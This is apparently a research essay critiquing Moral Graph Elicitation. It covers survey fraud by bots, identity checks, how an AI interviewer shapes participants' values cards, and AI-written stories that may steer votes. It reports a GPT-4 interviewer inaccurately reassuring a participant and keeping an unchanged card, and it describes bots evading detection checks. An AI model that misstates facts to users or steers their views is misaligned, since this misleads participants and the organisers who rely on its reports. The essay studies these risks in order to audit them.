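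Prolific paid for that study, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't shared the detector. The team also recruited only participants with high approval ratings. Zhang and colleagues' higher figure for Prolific could include humans who failed the tests for other reasons. A fair guess for a well-run panel is between almost none and a few in every hundred, or up to about 30 people in a trial of 500.

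Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood's result was narrower than the alarm suggested. His program completed surveys that he gave it, but to corrupt a real panel, a bot would also have to open an account, build a believable history and avoid detection over many studies. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound, and it corresponds to the account price *a* in the formula. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is less fair, because he published the part that generates the answers and held back the scripts that submit them.

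Both sides mainly measure fraud committed for money. Someone who runs bots to collect survey payments has no reason to prefer one values card over another, so their wisdom votes would add noise and might largely cancel out. A political attacker would cast every vote in the same direction, but would have had no reason to bother with most of the surveys in these studies. Low fraud rates today are therefore weak evidence that fraud would be rare in a process with real power over a popular chatbot.

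Real people who let a chatbot write their answers may be a bigger problem. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports that 6% of Prolific respondents said they used AI to generate or choose answers, while 73% said they didn't use it at all. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34% had used it on open-ended questions, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third in text-heavy crowd work. An MGE interview is almost all open-ended text. A participant who pastes in a chatbot's replies would pass any identity check, and may just want to sound articulate rather than cheat. The resulting card would record the chatbot's answers to the language model conducting the interview.

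Public comments on proposed US regulations are a closer parallel to an open MGE website, because anyone can send one in. *DOCKET* (2026) offers a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed rules. One air quality rule drew 700,000 comments, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issues they raise. Agencies could then treat form letters as a sign of how many people care, but not as separate technical evidence, and could flag near-identical AI comments from a single source.

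That remedy would not work well for MGE. Westwood's program varied its wording, and its answers to the same political question scored very low on a standard measure of text similarity. MGE also expects different people to submit matching values, which is why it merges duplicates. Merging stops an attacker from flooding the graph with copies of one card, but everyone whose card was merged still gets their own wisdom votes.

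### What does one fake interview buy?

The median participant in the trial took about 15 minutes to complete MGE. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) paid people on Prolific about $12 an hour, and at that rate paying a person for one interview would cost $3. The trial used about 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per participant, and a bot playing the participant might use a similar number. At an assumed price of $1 to $10 per million tokens, the bot would cost between 3.5 and 35 cents per interview. Westwood estimated about 5 cents for a typical survey.

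So 500 fake interviews would cost $1,500 with hired people and between $17.50 and $175 with bots. If a study's organiser paid $3 per interview, a bot would make a profit of at least $2.65 on each one, which is why Westwood sees ordinary fraud as a more immediate danger than foreign governments. The organiser also pays for its own model to interview each bot. Faking an interview with a bot therefore costs far less than giving a sincere one, and the argument depends on the opposite.

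An attacker who fakes a value gets a values card and three wisdom votes. The card does little more than let the attacker vote, because participants can vote without describing any experience of their own. Klingefjord and colleagues were pleased that participants could judge moral reasoning "without having lived through it themselves", but this means that insincere voters don't need lived experience either.

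In the simplest attack, therefore, members of a campaign tell the interviewer honestly what they care about, then vote for their side's cards from a list. Even perfect lie detection in the interview would not catch this, because nobody has faked a value. The section on coordinated votes discusses how many members this would take, and the section on rankings covers what mathematicians have proved about fake identities.

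The interview does make it harder for a campaign to vote on a particular pair of cards. The software chooses stories that are close to the participant's own card, so the campaign needs members whose cards resemble that pair. Some members might have to invent a value after all. This is harder for hired people, who may struggle to sound like an experienced nurse or a devout believer, than for bots, whose operator only has to change a line in the instructions.

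### Checking who is taking part

If the interview can't make faking difficult, the organiser has to do so through recruitment. Survey panels already check identities. CloudResearch, which runs one, requires a government ID and a matching selfie, and says that an AI agent would need stolen identities or hijacked accounts, which are hard to obtain in large numbers. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, describes "bank-grade" ID verification, more than 50 screening checks and, since February 2026, a tool that looks for non-human behaviour throughout a study. Both companies have a commercial interest in promoting their panels, but it is reasonable to think that such checks make fake accounts considerably harder to obtain.

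Identity checks do less about what happens after the account is open. Westwood notes that verifying a person at the start doesn't guarantee that the same person completes the survey. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker accounts for sale, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Prolific promises to refund researchers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an AI agent. That is fair compensation for a psychology experiment, but it would not undo a change to a chatbot's values. Identity checks also can't stop brigading, because the participants are real people who would pass them.

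Identity checks would also reduce privacy. Some participants in the abortion scenario told the interviewer that they had considered an abortion themselves. Many people would hesitate to disclose this after uploading a passport, and those with the most to lose would probably drop out first.

Personhood credentials are meant to solve the privacy problem. A trusted body, such as a government, confirms once that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential. They can then prove to a website that they are a person who hasn't already taken part, without revealing their name. This would stop one attacker from running hundreds of accounts, if the issuer is careful and honest. It wouldn't stop real people from renting out their credentials, pasting in a chatbot's answers or coordinating with each other. Anyone without a credential would lose their say, and the issuer could create credentials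 for any number of people who don't exist.

Limits on participation depend on the same kind of proof. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes limiting participants in an online deliberation to three disputes per round over the system's summaries of their views, to prevent flooding. People from under-represented groups would get up to five. The higher limit may be fair to those groups, but an attacker with many accounts would register them all as members of an under-represented group.

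A live conversation is harder to fake than a typed one. Litman's team invited respondents who looked like bots to video calls and found that they were people, many of them abroad and with limited English, who were doing surveys for the money. Automated video checks are less certain. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed one, compared with 17% of attempts by AI agents. But Westwood says models get past such checks easily, and his program does it by transcribing the sound and describing a still frame every three seconds. Agents built to pass these checks may succeed more often than general-purpose ones.

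Interviewing all 500 participants live for 15 minutes each would take 125 hours, which is feasible for a trial but not for a million people. Spot checks take less time. If 50 of the 500 are bots and the organiser calls 50 participants at random, the chance of missing every bot is below 1%. With only five bots, it is about 59%. A spot check is therefore likely to detect a large attack but can easily miss a small one, and it would not catch a hired person who has learned a script.

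### Inviting people at random

The strongest defence is for the organiser to choose the participants. If the organiser invites a random sample of addresses, nobody can volunteer, and fake accounts don't get invitations. Westwood thinks address-based samples are probably immune to his attack.

Suppose a campaign has 10,000 committed members among roughly 260 million American adults. On an open website, all 10,000 can take part. If the organiser instead writes to 10,000 random adults and 500 accept, the expected number of campaign members invited is about 0.4. Random invitation defeats both brigading and fake accounts, but it would protect a simple vote just as well, so a fair comparison between MGE and voting has to recruit people the same way for both.

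The 2023 trial fell between these two cases. Its participants matched the population on three characteristics, but they came from a pool of people who had signed up to do studies. An attacker with enough accounts in the pool could get some of them selected. If an organiser drew 500 people at random from a panel of 200,000, an attacker would need an average of 400 accounts to place one fake participant, which would be expensive even if each account were cheap.

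Random invitations are less effective against a large movement. Suppose one adult in 25 belongs to it, and its leaders have urged members to accept invitations. If half of them do, compared with 5% of everyone else, members will make up about 29% of the participants. The organiser can correct for age or party, but probably has no record of who belongs to the movement. Better pay and repeated reminders would help by bringing in more people who don't care much. The organiser should also keep the names secret until the process is over, so nobody can bribe or lobby the people on the list.

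A small invited sample would frustrate the designers, who want the moral graph to grow wiser as more people take part. But opening the process to everyone gives up the protection that invitations provide, and organisers can no longer assume that a person is typing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes the erosion of that assumption in the scope of its guidance on AI agents.

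As a compromise, anyone could submit a values card, but only a random, invited sample could cast the wisdom votes. Attackers could still add cards, but merging would absorb most of the copies, and for any that survived, the attackers would have to persuade voters they hadn't chosen. A hospice nurse who wasn't invited to vote could still contribute what she has learned to notice.

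## How far does the AI interviewer shape a person's values card?

A language model would interview the hospice nurse, decide which of her answers mattered and write her card in its own words. So even if every participant is a real person telling the truth, the moral graph contains the model's account of what they value. A campaign has to win people over one at a time, whereas a bias in the interviewer affects everyone who takes part.

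### Where the model decides

Suppose the nurse says that ChatGPT should be honest with families. That could mean several things, and Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate this with three different cards about honesty. Epistemic Humility focuses on doubts about a claim and the limits of what the speaker knows. Honest Exchange focuses on precise wording and openings for the other person to share their view. Embodied Authenticity focuses on chances to speak from the heart even when it feels risky.

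The nurse may care about all of these. Her card will probably be close to the first if the interviewer asks about a time she was unsure of a prognosis, and close to the third if it asks about a time she found it hard to speak up. The model writes its follow-up questions during the interview, so two nurses with the same outlook could get different cards.

The model also separates values from things that are only a means to something else. If the nurse says she makes sure the family has signed the right forms, the model might drop this as merely practical, though she may see careful paperwork as part of looking after people. Klingefjord and colleagues admit in a footnote that the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental, which GPT-4 had to make during conversations in the trial, is "a bit vague".

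A separate prompt then turns what is left into a card. The designers see an advantage in having a model write the cards, because they can tune how specific the cards are to help them apply to new situations. The Meaning Alignment Institute's design post adds that the model's wording makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same card. That is a sensible aim for a public process, but it conflicts with accuracy, because a sentence that a Baptist and an atheist will both accept may not be one that either would have written.

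### What happens when two cards match

The last decision is whether the participant's card enters the graph at all. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the merging process in an appendix. The pool of accepted cards starts empty. When an interview ends, the model drafts a card. Before showing it to the participant, the system looks for a match in the pool, comparing only the attentional policies and not the titles or summaries. If it finds a match, the existing card replaces the draft. Otherwise, the draft joins the pool.

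Besides the two tests described earlier, the cards must be about equally detailed, and both authors would have to agree that any difference between their lists was an oversight. The system has a model guess how the two authors, who are strangers, would react to each other's cards, rather than asking them.

Under the looser standard in the earlier design post, two values are identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. One nurse might tell families the truth because they have a right to it, and another because lies come out in the end. Both would make the same choices, so the looser standard would merge their values, while the stricter one should keep them separate. Much of the case for values cards depends on distinguishing such people, so it matters which standard the model applies in practice.

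About 485 people produced a values card, and the final graph had 85 values. If each person contributed one card, the system merged about 400 of them into others, so roughly four in five participants are represented in the graph by a card from someone else's interview.

Reassuringly, 95% of participants felt well represented by the merged card. But under the published procedure, a participant whose card matched an existing one saw the existing card and not the draft from their own interview, so they could judge whether it sounded right but not whether their draft would have been better. Klingefjord and colleagues think they could raise the figure to 99% with some changes, but they don't explain what happened to the cards of the other 5%.

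The number of cards in the pool can also depend on the order in which people arrive, even if they say the same things. Suppose the model would match card A with card B, and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, A and C both merge into it and the pool has one card. If A comes first, B merges into A, C matches nothing, and the pool has two. This couldn't happen under the strict definition, because if A is exactly the same as B, and B as C, then A is exactly the same as C. A model's judgement of similarity may not follow that rule.

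The interviewer's influence on the cards matters for the outcome because the designers write stories and collect votes only for cards in the pool. If the interviewer leaves out a concern and no other card contains it, participants cannot vote for it later.

### The abortion interview

Klingefjord and colleagues print only one interview in full, with the most ideological participant in the abortion scenario, and they present it as a success. It shows how the interviewer works, though a single interview can't show how often something happens.

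The participant began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want. They said that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. When the interviewer asked for a personal story, the participant eventually described once thinking they were pregnant. They said they would have had an abortion because they were in college and more concerned about themselves.

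The interviewer replied that the participant seemed to have been "torn between your personal situation and your faith". The participant had not mentioned any such conflict. A little later, they recalled being scared and worried, and said they hadn't fully considered the outcome of their actions. The interviewer summed this up as a habit of paying attention, when making decisions, to fear and worry, the feelings of others and the full outcomes. The summary thus presented something the participant regretted not doing as something they do.

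The AI interviewer then asked whether consulting the Bible made the participant feel more confident and more aligned with their values. The participant said yes to both, in nearly the same words as the question.

The interviewer asked six questions before the card appeared, and began each one with a summary of the participant's feelings or values. Good human interviewers do this to check that they have understood, but it also gives the other person a phrase to repeat.

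Under the resulting card, Religious Adherence, ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. Its four lines compare with the interview as follows.

| What the card looks for | Closest thing the participant had said |
|---|---|
| Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions | The Bible tells Christians what to do in almost any circumstance |
| Feelings of loyalty and blessing when following religious principles | No mention of either; the feelings they described were fear and worry, and later confidence, which the interviewer suggested |
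| Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs | The girl should do what Jesus would want |
| Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs | They hadn't fully considered the outcome of their actions |

The card leaves out the soul, the baby's pain and the sacredness of life, although these were the participant's first reasons. The designers would call "abortion is murder" an ideological statement and expect the interviewer to ask about the value behind it. But "life is sacred" sounds like something a person wants to honour for its own sake, which is close to the designers' definition of a value.

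The printed interview doesn't show whether GPT-4 drafted this card from scratch or the system took it from the pool, so the loyalty and blessing may come from another person's conversation. Either way, the interviewer presented the card as an attempt to capture what this participant had shared.

The participant accepted the card only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate the participant's own. The interviewer answered that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", but the participant still said no. The interviewer then said the process was about how their values might guide ChatGPT's interactions "with you specifically". The participant said yes, but only with fellow Christians. The interviewer thanked them for submitting their value, and the card did not change.

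Both reassurances were wrong. MGE builds a shared target for a model that many people use, and the designers want cards to apply beyond the situation that produced them. This scenario concerns a Christian girl, so here the card does roughly what the participant wanted. But its text covers a user of any religion, which the participant had refused to support, and the model could have written the participant's condition into the card.

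There is no sign that anyone told GPT-4 to favour religious pluralism. It seems to have been steering an awkward conversation to a polite end. Even so, the moral graph lists a participant who believes that only one religion is true as the author of a card that supports people of all religions.

### Does approval show that a card is accurate?

The designers' main evidence for the cards is that participants approve of them. But people often fail to notice when someone gives them back an altered version of their own opinion, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

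Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated general principles and the rest rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and some of its statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over the back of the board, the slip stuck there and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning, next to the ratings they had already given.

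The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed. Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had first said. Participants missed 31% of reversals even when they had chosen an end of the scale. They were more likely to notice a reversal when they felt strongly about the particular statement, but those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

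One step in the procedure was much like the MGE interviewer's summaries. After a participant read out a statement, the experimenter restated the attitude as a question, such as "so you do agree that…?", and the participant explained why.

The effect also appeared during an election campaign in Sweden. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's survey answers to put them in the opposing political camp, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. In Argentina, by contrast, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found that swapped answers didn't change how people intended to vote. People were also less confident in the swapped answers, even when they hadn't noticed the swap.

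MGE participants have some advantages over the people in the park. They have just spent several messages putting their views into words, which is more memorable than circling a number, and the interviewer asks them outright whether the card is right. But the interviewer's errors are subtler than a reversed answer, so they may be easier to miss. Someone who would notice that a card called abortion harmless might not notice "loyalty and blessing".

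Cards also tend to be flattering. A values card describes its author as someone who pays attention to thoughtful things, and few people will object to that. *Depolarizing American voters*, a study that gave people false feedback about how open-minded they were, used only positive descriptions. The researchers noted that the result might have been different if they had called people "wishy-washy".

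A simpler explanation for high approval is that some people agree with whatever a survey puts to them. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that this effect is around 10% in human surveys, and one explanation is reluctance to contradict an apparent authority. An effect of that size can't account for most of the 95% approval, since subtracting ten points still leaves 85%. But we can't tell from this arithmetic or the survey how many people would have approved a card that was wrong.

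### Leading the witness

The Meaning Alignment Institute attributed the danger it calls "Leading the Witness" to the limits its process places on the vocabulary and scope of the discussion, and to its use of a language model to help each participant organize their thoughts. The institute also worried that the interview would work better for people with more education or better English, and planned to collect data on all these problems in the trial.

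The published results don't settle how far the interviewer shapes a person's values card. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants came away with a clearer idea of what was important to them, and count this in the process's favour. They may well be right, but people whose interviewer had planted an idea would also feel that they had learned something about themselves.

Most research on AI interviewers doesn't address this either. According to *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), researchers have largely judged these systems by their output, such as how informative the answers are compared with those from a web form. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, covers three studies and finds no reports of the interviewer inventing questions or asking them out of order. The review describes the quality of model-written follow-up questions as unclear, and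 almost all of MGE's questions are of this kind.

There is better evidence that a biased chatbot can shift political views. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans through Prolific, about half Democrats and half Republicans. They randomly assigned each person to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models, but the experiment can be repeated without a better model.

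In the first task, people gave their opinion on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to leave), then asked the chatbot about them and gave their opinion again. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved towards support more than those who talked to the neutral one, with about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift (coefficient 0.98). On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot multiplied those odds by about four in both parties.

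In the second task, each participant played a mayor dividing money among four services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 points and welfare's by 2.7, and raised public safety's by 3.0 and veterans' by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot gave education 5.0 points more and public safety 6.6 less.

People exchanged about five messages with the chatbot on average, half as many as the participant sent in the abortion interview. Of those given a biased chatbot, 54% recognised the bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them, although the sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The chatbots used similar persuasion techniques and differed mostly in what they emphasised, which an interviewer can also choose without ever arguing. The conservative chatbot, for example,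 talked more about safety and security.

The neutral chatbot is perhaps the closest comparison to MGE. It had no instructions to take sides, yet on the liberal-leaning topics it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The parallel is limited, though, because Fisher and colleagues chose topics that people knew little about, and people were asking the chatbot for information. The MGE interviewer asks people about their own lives, about which they have far more information than it does.

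### What a model leaves out of a life

Even if the interviewer asks neutral questions, the model still has to condense the conversation into a few lines, and it may consistently leave out certain kinds of content.

Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, worked with psychologists who had interviewed Americans about their life stories. They had three small open models summarise 154 of these interviews, and told them to focus on how each person finds meaning in life and to list the person's core values. These instructions are close to those in the MGE prompt.

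Resilience, family and personal growth came up most often as values. That may partly reflect what people said, but language models also tend to end stories on a positive note. Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. They repeatedly remarked that the models skipped or played down painful events. One woman had talked at length about being molested as a child, and the summary didn't mention it. Another interviewee, who was Black, described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, which a model summarised as "hatred for white people".

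The team also told the models the person's race and gender, and all three became less likely to list growth or self-awareness among the values of Black men. Many of the shifts were small, and a larger model might do better, though Subbiah and colleagues suspect that size alone won't remove the problem. No interviewee checked these summaries. An MGE participant could at least object to the word "hatred", but an omission is harder to catch because the participant has to remember what is missing from the card.

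If GPT-4 similarly favors growth, it could push cards in that direction without anyone intending it. In the abortion interview, the interviewer told the participant that part of what they valued was "the process of maturation and reflection". The winning card in that religious branch of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth". The emphasis on growth may simply reflect what thoughtful Christians said, and one example can't show which explanation is right.

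*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) points in a similar direction. In the study, 20 people in their twenties chatted casually with an AI companion over several weeks. A model then filled in a 57-question values survey on each person's behalf, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own. Across 19 values, the correlation was about 0.58, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ranking. The model's score matched the person's exactly 30% of the time and fell within one point on a six-point scale 64% of the time. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition, which would favour personal conscience in a dispute with scripture.

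One participant had rated his country's security 5 out of 6 in importance, and the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. After reading the model's explanation that he didn't really think about his country's security, he agreed with the model. Yun and colleagues think the fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer. But he may have been right the second time, and an outsider has no obvious way to tell.

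Even an accurate portrait of a person may not tell an AI what that person wants it to do. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) ran AI interviews of about an hour with 46 adults. Each interview had ten broad questions and three to five follow-ups that the model wrote in response to the answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas that set one value against another, and GPT-5 tried to predict each person's answers from their transcript.

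The model predicted 40.0% of decisions correctly with the full interview transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. A second model reviewed 453 wrong predictions and classified 85% of them as cases where the transcript contained nothing to distinguish the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did help the model predict personality type, so they contained information about people, but not about these decisions.

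The MGE interview is shorter but starts much closer to a decision, because the participant says what ChatGPT should include in its reply to one particular question. In the abortion case, the participant's opening answer was unambiguous, and the interview then moved away from it to more general things they care about, as its designers intended. A card like Religious Adherence may describe the participant fairly and still be a worse guide to the reply they would want the girl to receive than their first sentence. The designers could test this by asking participants to choose between several replies, then checking whether a model predicts their choices better with the card than without it.

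### Ways to check the interviewer

The participant's right to edit the card is the first safeguard. It failed in the abortion interview because the participant had to ask the interviewer for the change, and the interviewer talked them out of it. Letting people rewrite the card themselves in a text box would fix that, as would counting a conditional yes as a no. Asking people how confident they are in each line would also help. If the Argentine result holds for values, low confidence could flag lines that people accept without recognising them as their own.

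Other people can check a values card against the stored interview transcript. This is more reliable than asking the participant again later, because accepting a wrong version can change what people remember. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 volunteers watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it, and the experimenters secretly altered some of the answers. When volunteers accepted an altered answer, their later answer moved towards it 68% of the time.

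Su and colleagues used a clear test that would transfer well to auditing values cards. Their auditing models had to support every claim about a transcript with an exact quotation, and software checked that the quotation was in the transcript. An MGE auditor could require the same for each line of a card, counting only words that the participant used before the interviewer did. "Loyalty and blessing" would fail, and "more confident" would also fail because the interviewer said it first. At ten minutes each, people could check all 485 interviews from the trial in about 80 hours. For merged cards, the auditor would have to compare the card with each person's transcript, not just the interview that produced it.

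Organisers could also give the interviewer less freedom. Su and colleagues had 26 of their participants answer four fixed follow-up questions as well as the model's own. Predictions were 39.4% accurate with the fixed questions and 40.2% with the model's own, a difference well within chance. The study was small and tested a different task, but it suggests that a process might lose little by using a published list of questions, which outsiders could check for bias beforehand.

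Another option is to use several interviewer models. In *Recalibrating the Compass*, Peng and Yang (2025) recommend comparing the output of different models, much as social scientists check whether two human coders agree. They also warn that models are less reliable on morally or politically ambiguous tasks. Agreement between models wouldn't prove that they are neutral, because they may share a bias, as the three models in the life-story study did when they played down growth in Black men.

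Random assignment would make the comparison more informative. Suppose half of 500 participants talk to one model and half to another, and 20% of the first group but 30% of the second end up with cards about personal growth. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in a hundred trials, so the organiser would have good reason to attribute it to the interviewer. A five-point gap would be much harder to interpret, since chance would produce one that large nearly one time in five. A trial of that size could therefore detect a strong bias but might miss a mild one. The organiser could also repeat the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, deliberately giving one interviewer a hidden political slant to measure how much it affects the cards.

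Finally, the organiser could test how much people's approval of their cards means by showing them a decoy card. Yun and colleagues asked participants to rate AI answers written to sound like them, without telling them where each answer came from. On personal questions, answers based on a participant's own chats averaged 4.83 out of 6, and answers based on opposite values averaged 2.27. But answers based on random values still averaged 3.70, partly because they were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone. A plausible card from another participant in the same scenario would therefore be a fairer decoy than a card with opposite values, which would be too easy to reject.

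Each participant would see the draft from their own interview next to the decoy, in random order, and pick the one that fits better. If the drafts contained nothing personal, about half of 500 people would choose their own, and more than 55% would do so by luck only about 1% of the time. The organiser could repeat the test with the merged card in place of the decoy to see how much people lose when the system replaces their draft. Neither test would detect a value planted by the interviewer, because a participant who had been persuaded would sincerely pick the card containing it. To detect planted values, the organiser would need the randomly assigned interviewers.

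## Can the organiser or the AI-written stories steer the result?

Participants can recognise when a values card misrepresents them, but they can't check a transition story the same way because it describes an invented person. A language model picks the two cards, proposes which is wiser and writes the story, and the participant only answers yes, no or not sure.

### How the model writes a story

Klingefjord and colleagues print what the model wrote at each step of its prompt chain for the move from Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity.

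It first presents the narrator as having wanted discipline for achievement and personal growth. It then adds that curiosity can drive growth more powerfully "than discipline alone".

The model then goes through the attentional policies on the discipline card. It replaces inspiring examples of discipline with examples of curious people, and strategies for instilling discipline with guiding someone towards their passions. In its version, the sense of achievement is greater when nobody has to force themselves. Finally, it turns these changes into the astronomy story, which is about 110 words long.

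The model never has to judge whether the move is an improvement. The prompts assume that the two values share a purpose and that the second clarifies the first. Klingefjord and colleagues openly write that they craft the stories "to imply" a gain in wisdom. That is a reasonable way to explain their unusual definition of wisdom, but it also makes every story an argument for answering yes.

The printed story favours curiosity in several small ways. Discipline leaves the narrator "exhausted and uninspired", while curiosity makes their eyes light up, a phrase from the Igniting Curiosity card. The narrator seems to be an adult with a hobby, and nobody in the story has to finish anything dull, whereas the scenario concerns a child who won't do his homework.

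The model's intermediate answer was that curiosity is better than discipline alone, which might be a reason to combine them. A link in the graph means something stronger, that curiosity makes discipline unnecessary in that context.

### Would the opposite story work just as well?

The model could have written the opposite story, in which the narrator moves from curiosity to discipline. The narrator used to follow whatever caught their interest, and kept taking up instruments and abandoning them. Then a friend talked them into practising the piano for 20 minutes every morning, whether they felt like it or not. After a few months they could play music they loved, and realised that discipline had given them what they had hoped to get by following their curiosity. The shared purpose is still achievement and personal growth, and the narrator has still learned something. Many people would probably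 say that this narrator had become wiser too.

If GPT-4 can write a convincing story for any transition, the votes mostly measure which story it wrote. The Meaning Alignment Institute raised a similar worry about a future superintelligence that might add its own links to the graph. One of the institute's conditions was that moral reasoning must be "hard to counterfeit", so that an AI couldn't produce good-sounding reasoning for arbitrary transitions. The same condition should apply to GPT-4, since the present graph depends on its stories, but the trial didn't test whether GPT-4 meets it.

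Of the 71 possible links in the trial with enough votes to consider, the institute dropped only two because participants disagreed about the direction. This broad agreement could mean that the stories didn't steer people, but we would also expect it if most people had read a persuasive story in one direction. According to the institute, voters could also answer that the person had become less wise or had only moved to a parallel concern, though the later paper doesn't mention these options. Even with them, someone who reads only the astronomy story doesn't see the case for discipline.

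Participants may also have approved of cards too readily. In a separate step, they saw a mixture of cards and chose the ones they thought would be wise to apply in their scenario. They chose cards written for other scenarios 38.3% of the time and cards written for their own 38.2% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that values cards generalise to new situations, but the rates would also be similar if people chose whichever cards sounded good.

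A control could settle much of this. The model would write a story in each direction for every pair, and the software would randomly show half the participants one version and half the other. Let F be the share who accept the original story and R the share who accept the reversed one. If everyone had a settled view of which value is wiser and the story made no difference, nobody would accept both, so F + R could not exceed 100%. Any excess gives a minimum for the people who would accept either:

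share who would say yes both ways ≥ F + R − 100%

If 80% of participants accept the move from discipline to curiosity and 25% accept the reverse, at least 5% would have said yes to whichever story they got, and people evidently see a difference between the values. If the figures are 80% and 70%, that minimum rises to half.

A high figure wouldn't prove that the stories had fooled anyone. A scattered person may become wiser by learning discipline and a rigid person by learning curiosity, so a careful reader could accept both stories. But then the graph shouldn't record either value as wiser in every case where motivation is an issue.

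With three stories each, the 500 participants could cast at most 1,500 votes, or 15 for each of the 100 links in the graph. That is too few to run this test link by link, but pooling all the stories would give 750 votes in each direction, enough to estimate the excess to within about five percentage points. The team could have done this with the same participants for little more than the cost of generating the extra stories.

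Klingefjord and colleagues also suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' interviews. The model would then no longer make up the stories, but whoever chose which ones to show would still influence the vote, because real people change in both directions. The participant in the printed abortion interview had matured in their faith and given up a pro-choice view, while other believers have moved the opposite way. A campaign could also send in invented stories.

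### How far can a short text move people?

The largest study of AI persuasion gives a rough idea of how much AI-written stories could sway participants. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In the condition closest to a transition story, people read a 200-word message and had no conversation. Compared with a control group, a message by GPT-4o moved their agreement by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and one by GPT-4.5 by 6.9. Conversation added another 3 to 3.6 points. About 40% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained a month later, but MGE participants vote straight after reading, before the effect can fade.

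These are shifts in average opinion, so they don't translate directly into votes. Suppose people are evenly split over a pair of values, and their opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points. A story that moved everyone by 6.5 points would turn the even split into a majority of about 60% for whichever value the model's story favoured. If only 20% were inclined to accept the move, the same story would raise that to about 28%. An effect of this size could decide close pairs, but it could not win a majority for a value that a large majority rejects.

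The real effect might be smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling, and supplying facts and evidence worked best. A transition story contains almost no facts. Two strategies that appeal to people's moral outlook or personal experience did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), model-written narratives made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions but hardly changed how accurate their decisions were.

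The effect might also be larger, because most people have views on immigration or tax, but few have considered whether curiosity is wiser than discipline when motivation is an issue. The participant also has to judge a narrator who has just said they learned something. *ARGUS* (2026) found that arguments on ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, succeeded more often when they were more like stories. That is only a correlation, and it may arise because good writers tell more stories.

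*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that most of this research concerns public policy and uses British and American samples. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment on moral judgements, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and then to discuss some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to raise low ratings and lower high ones. On a nine-point scale, low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and the changes lasted at least two weeks. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

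The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation, but with so few participants the size of the effect is uncertain.

The best evidence that a model can argue equally well in both directions comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). The study asked 3,996 Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had a model argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The two effects were statistically indistinguishable, although a fact-checking model classed 91% of the theories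 as false. The standard version of GPT-4o did about as well in both directions.

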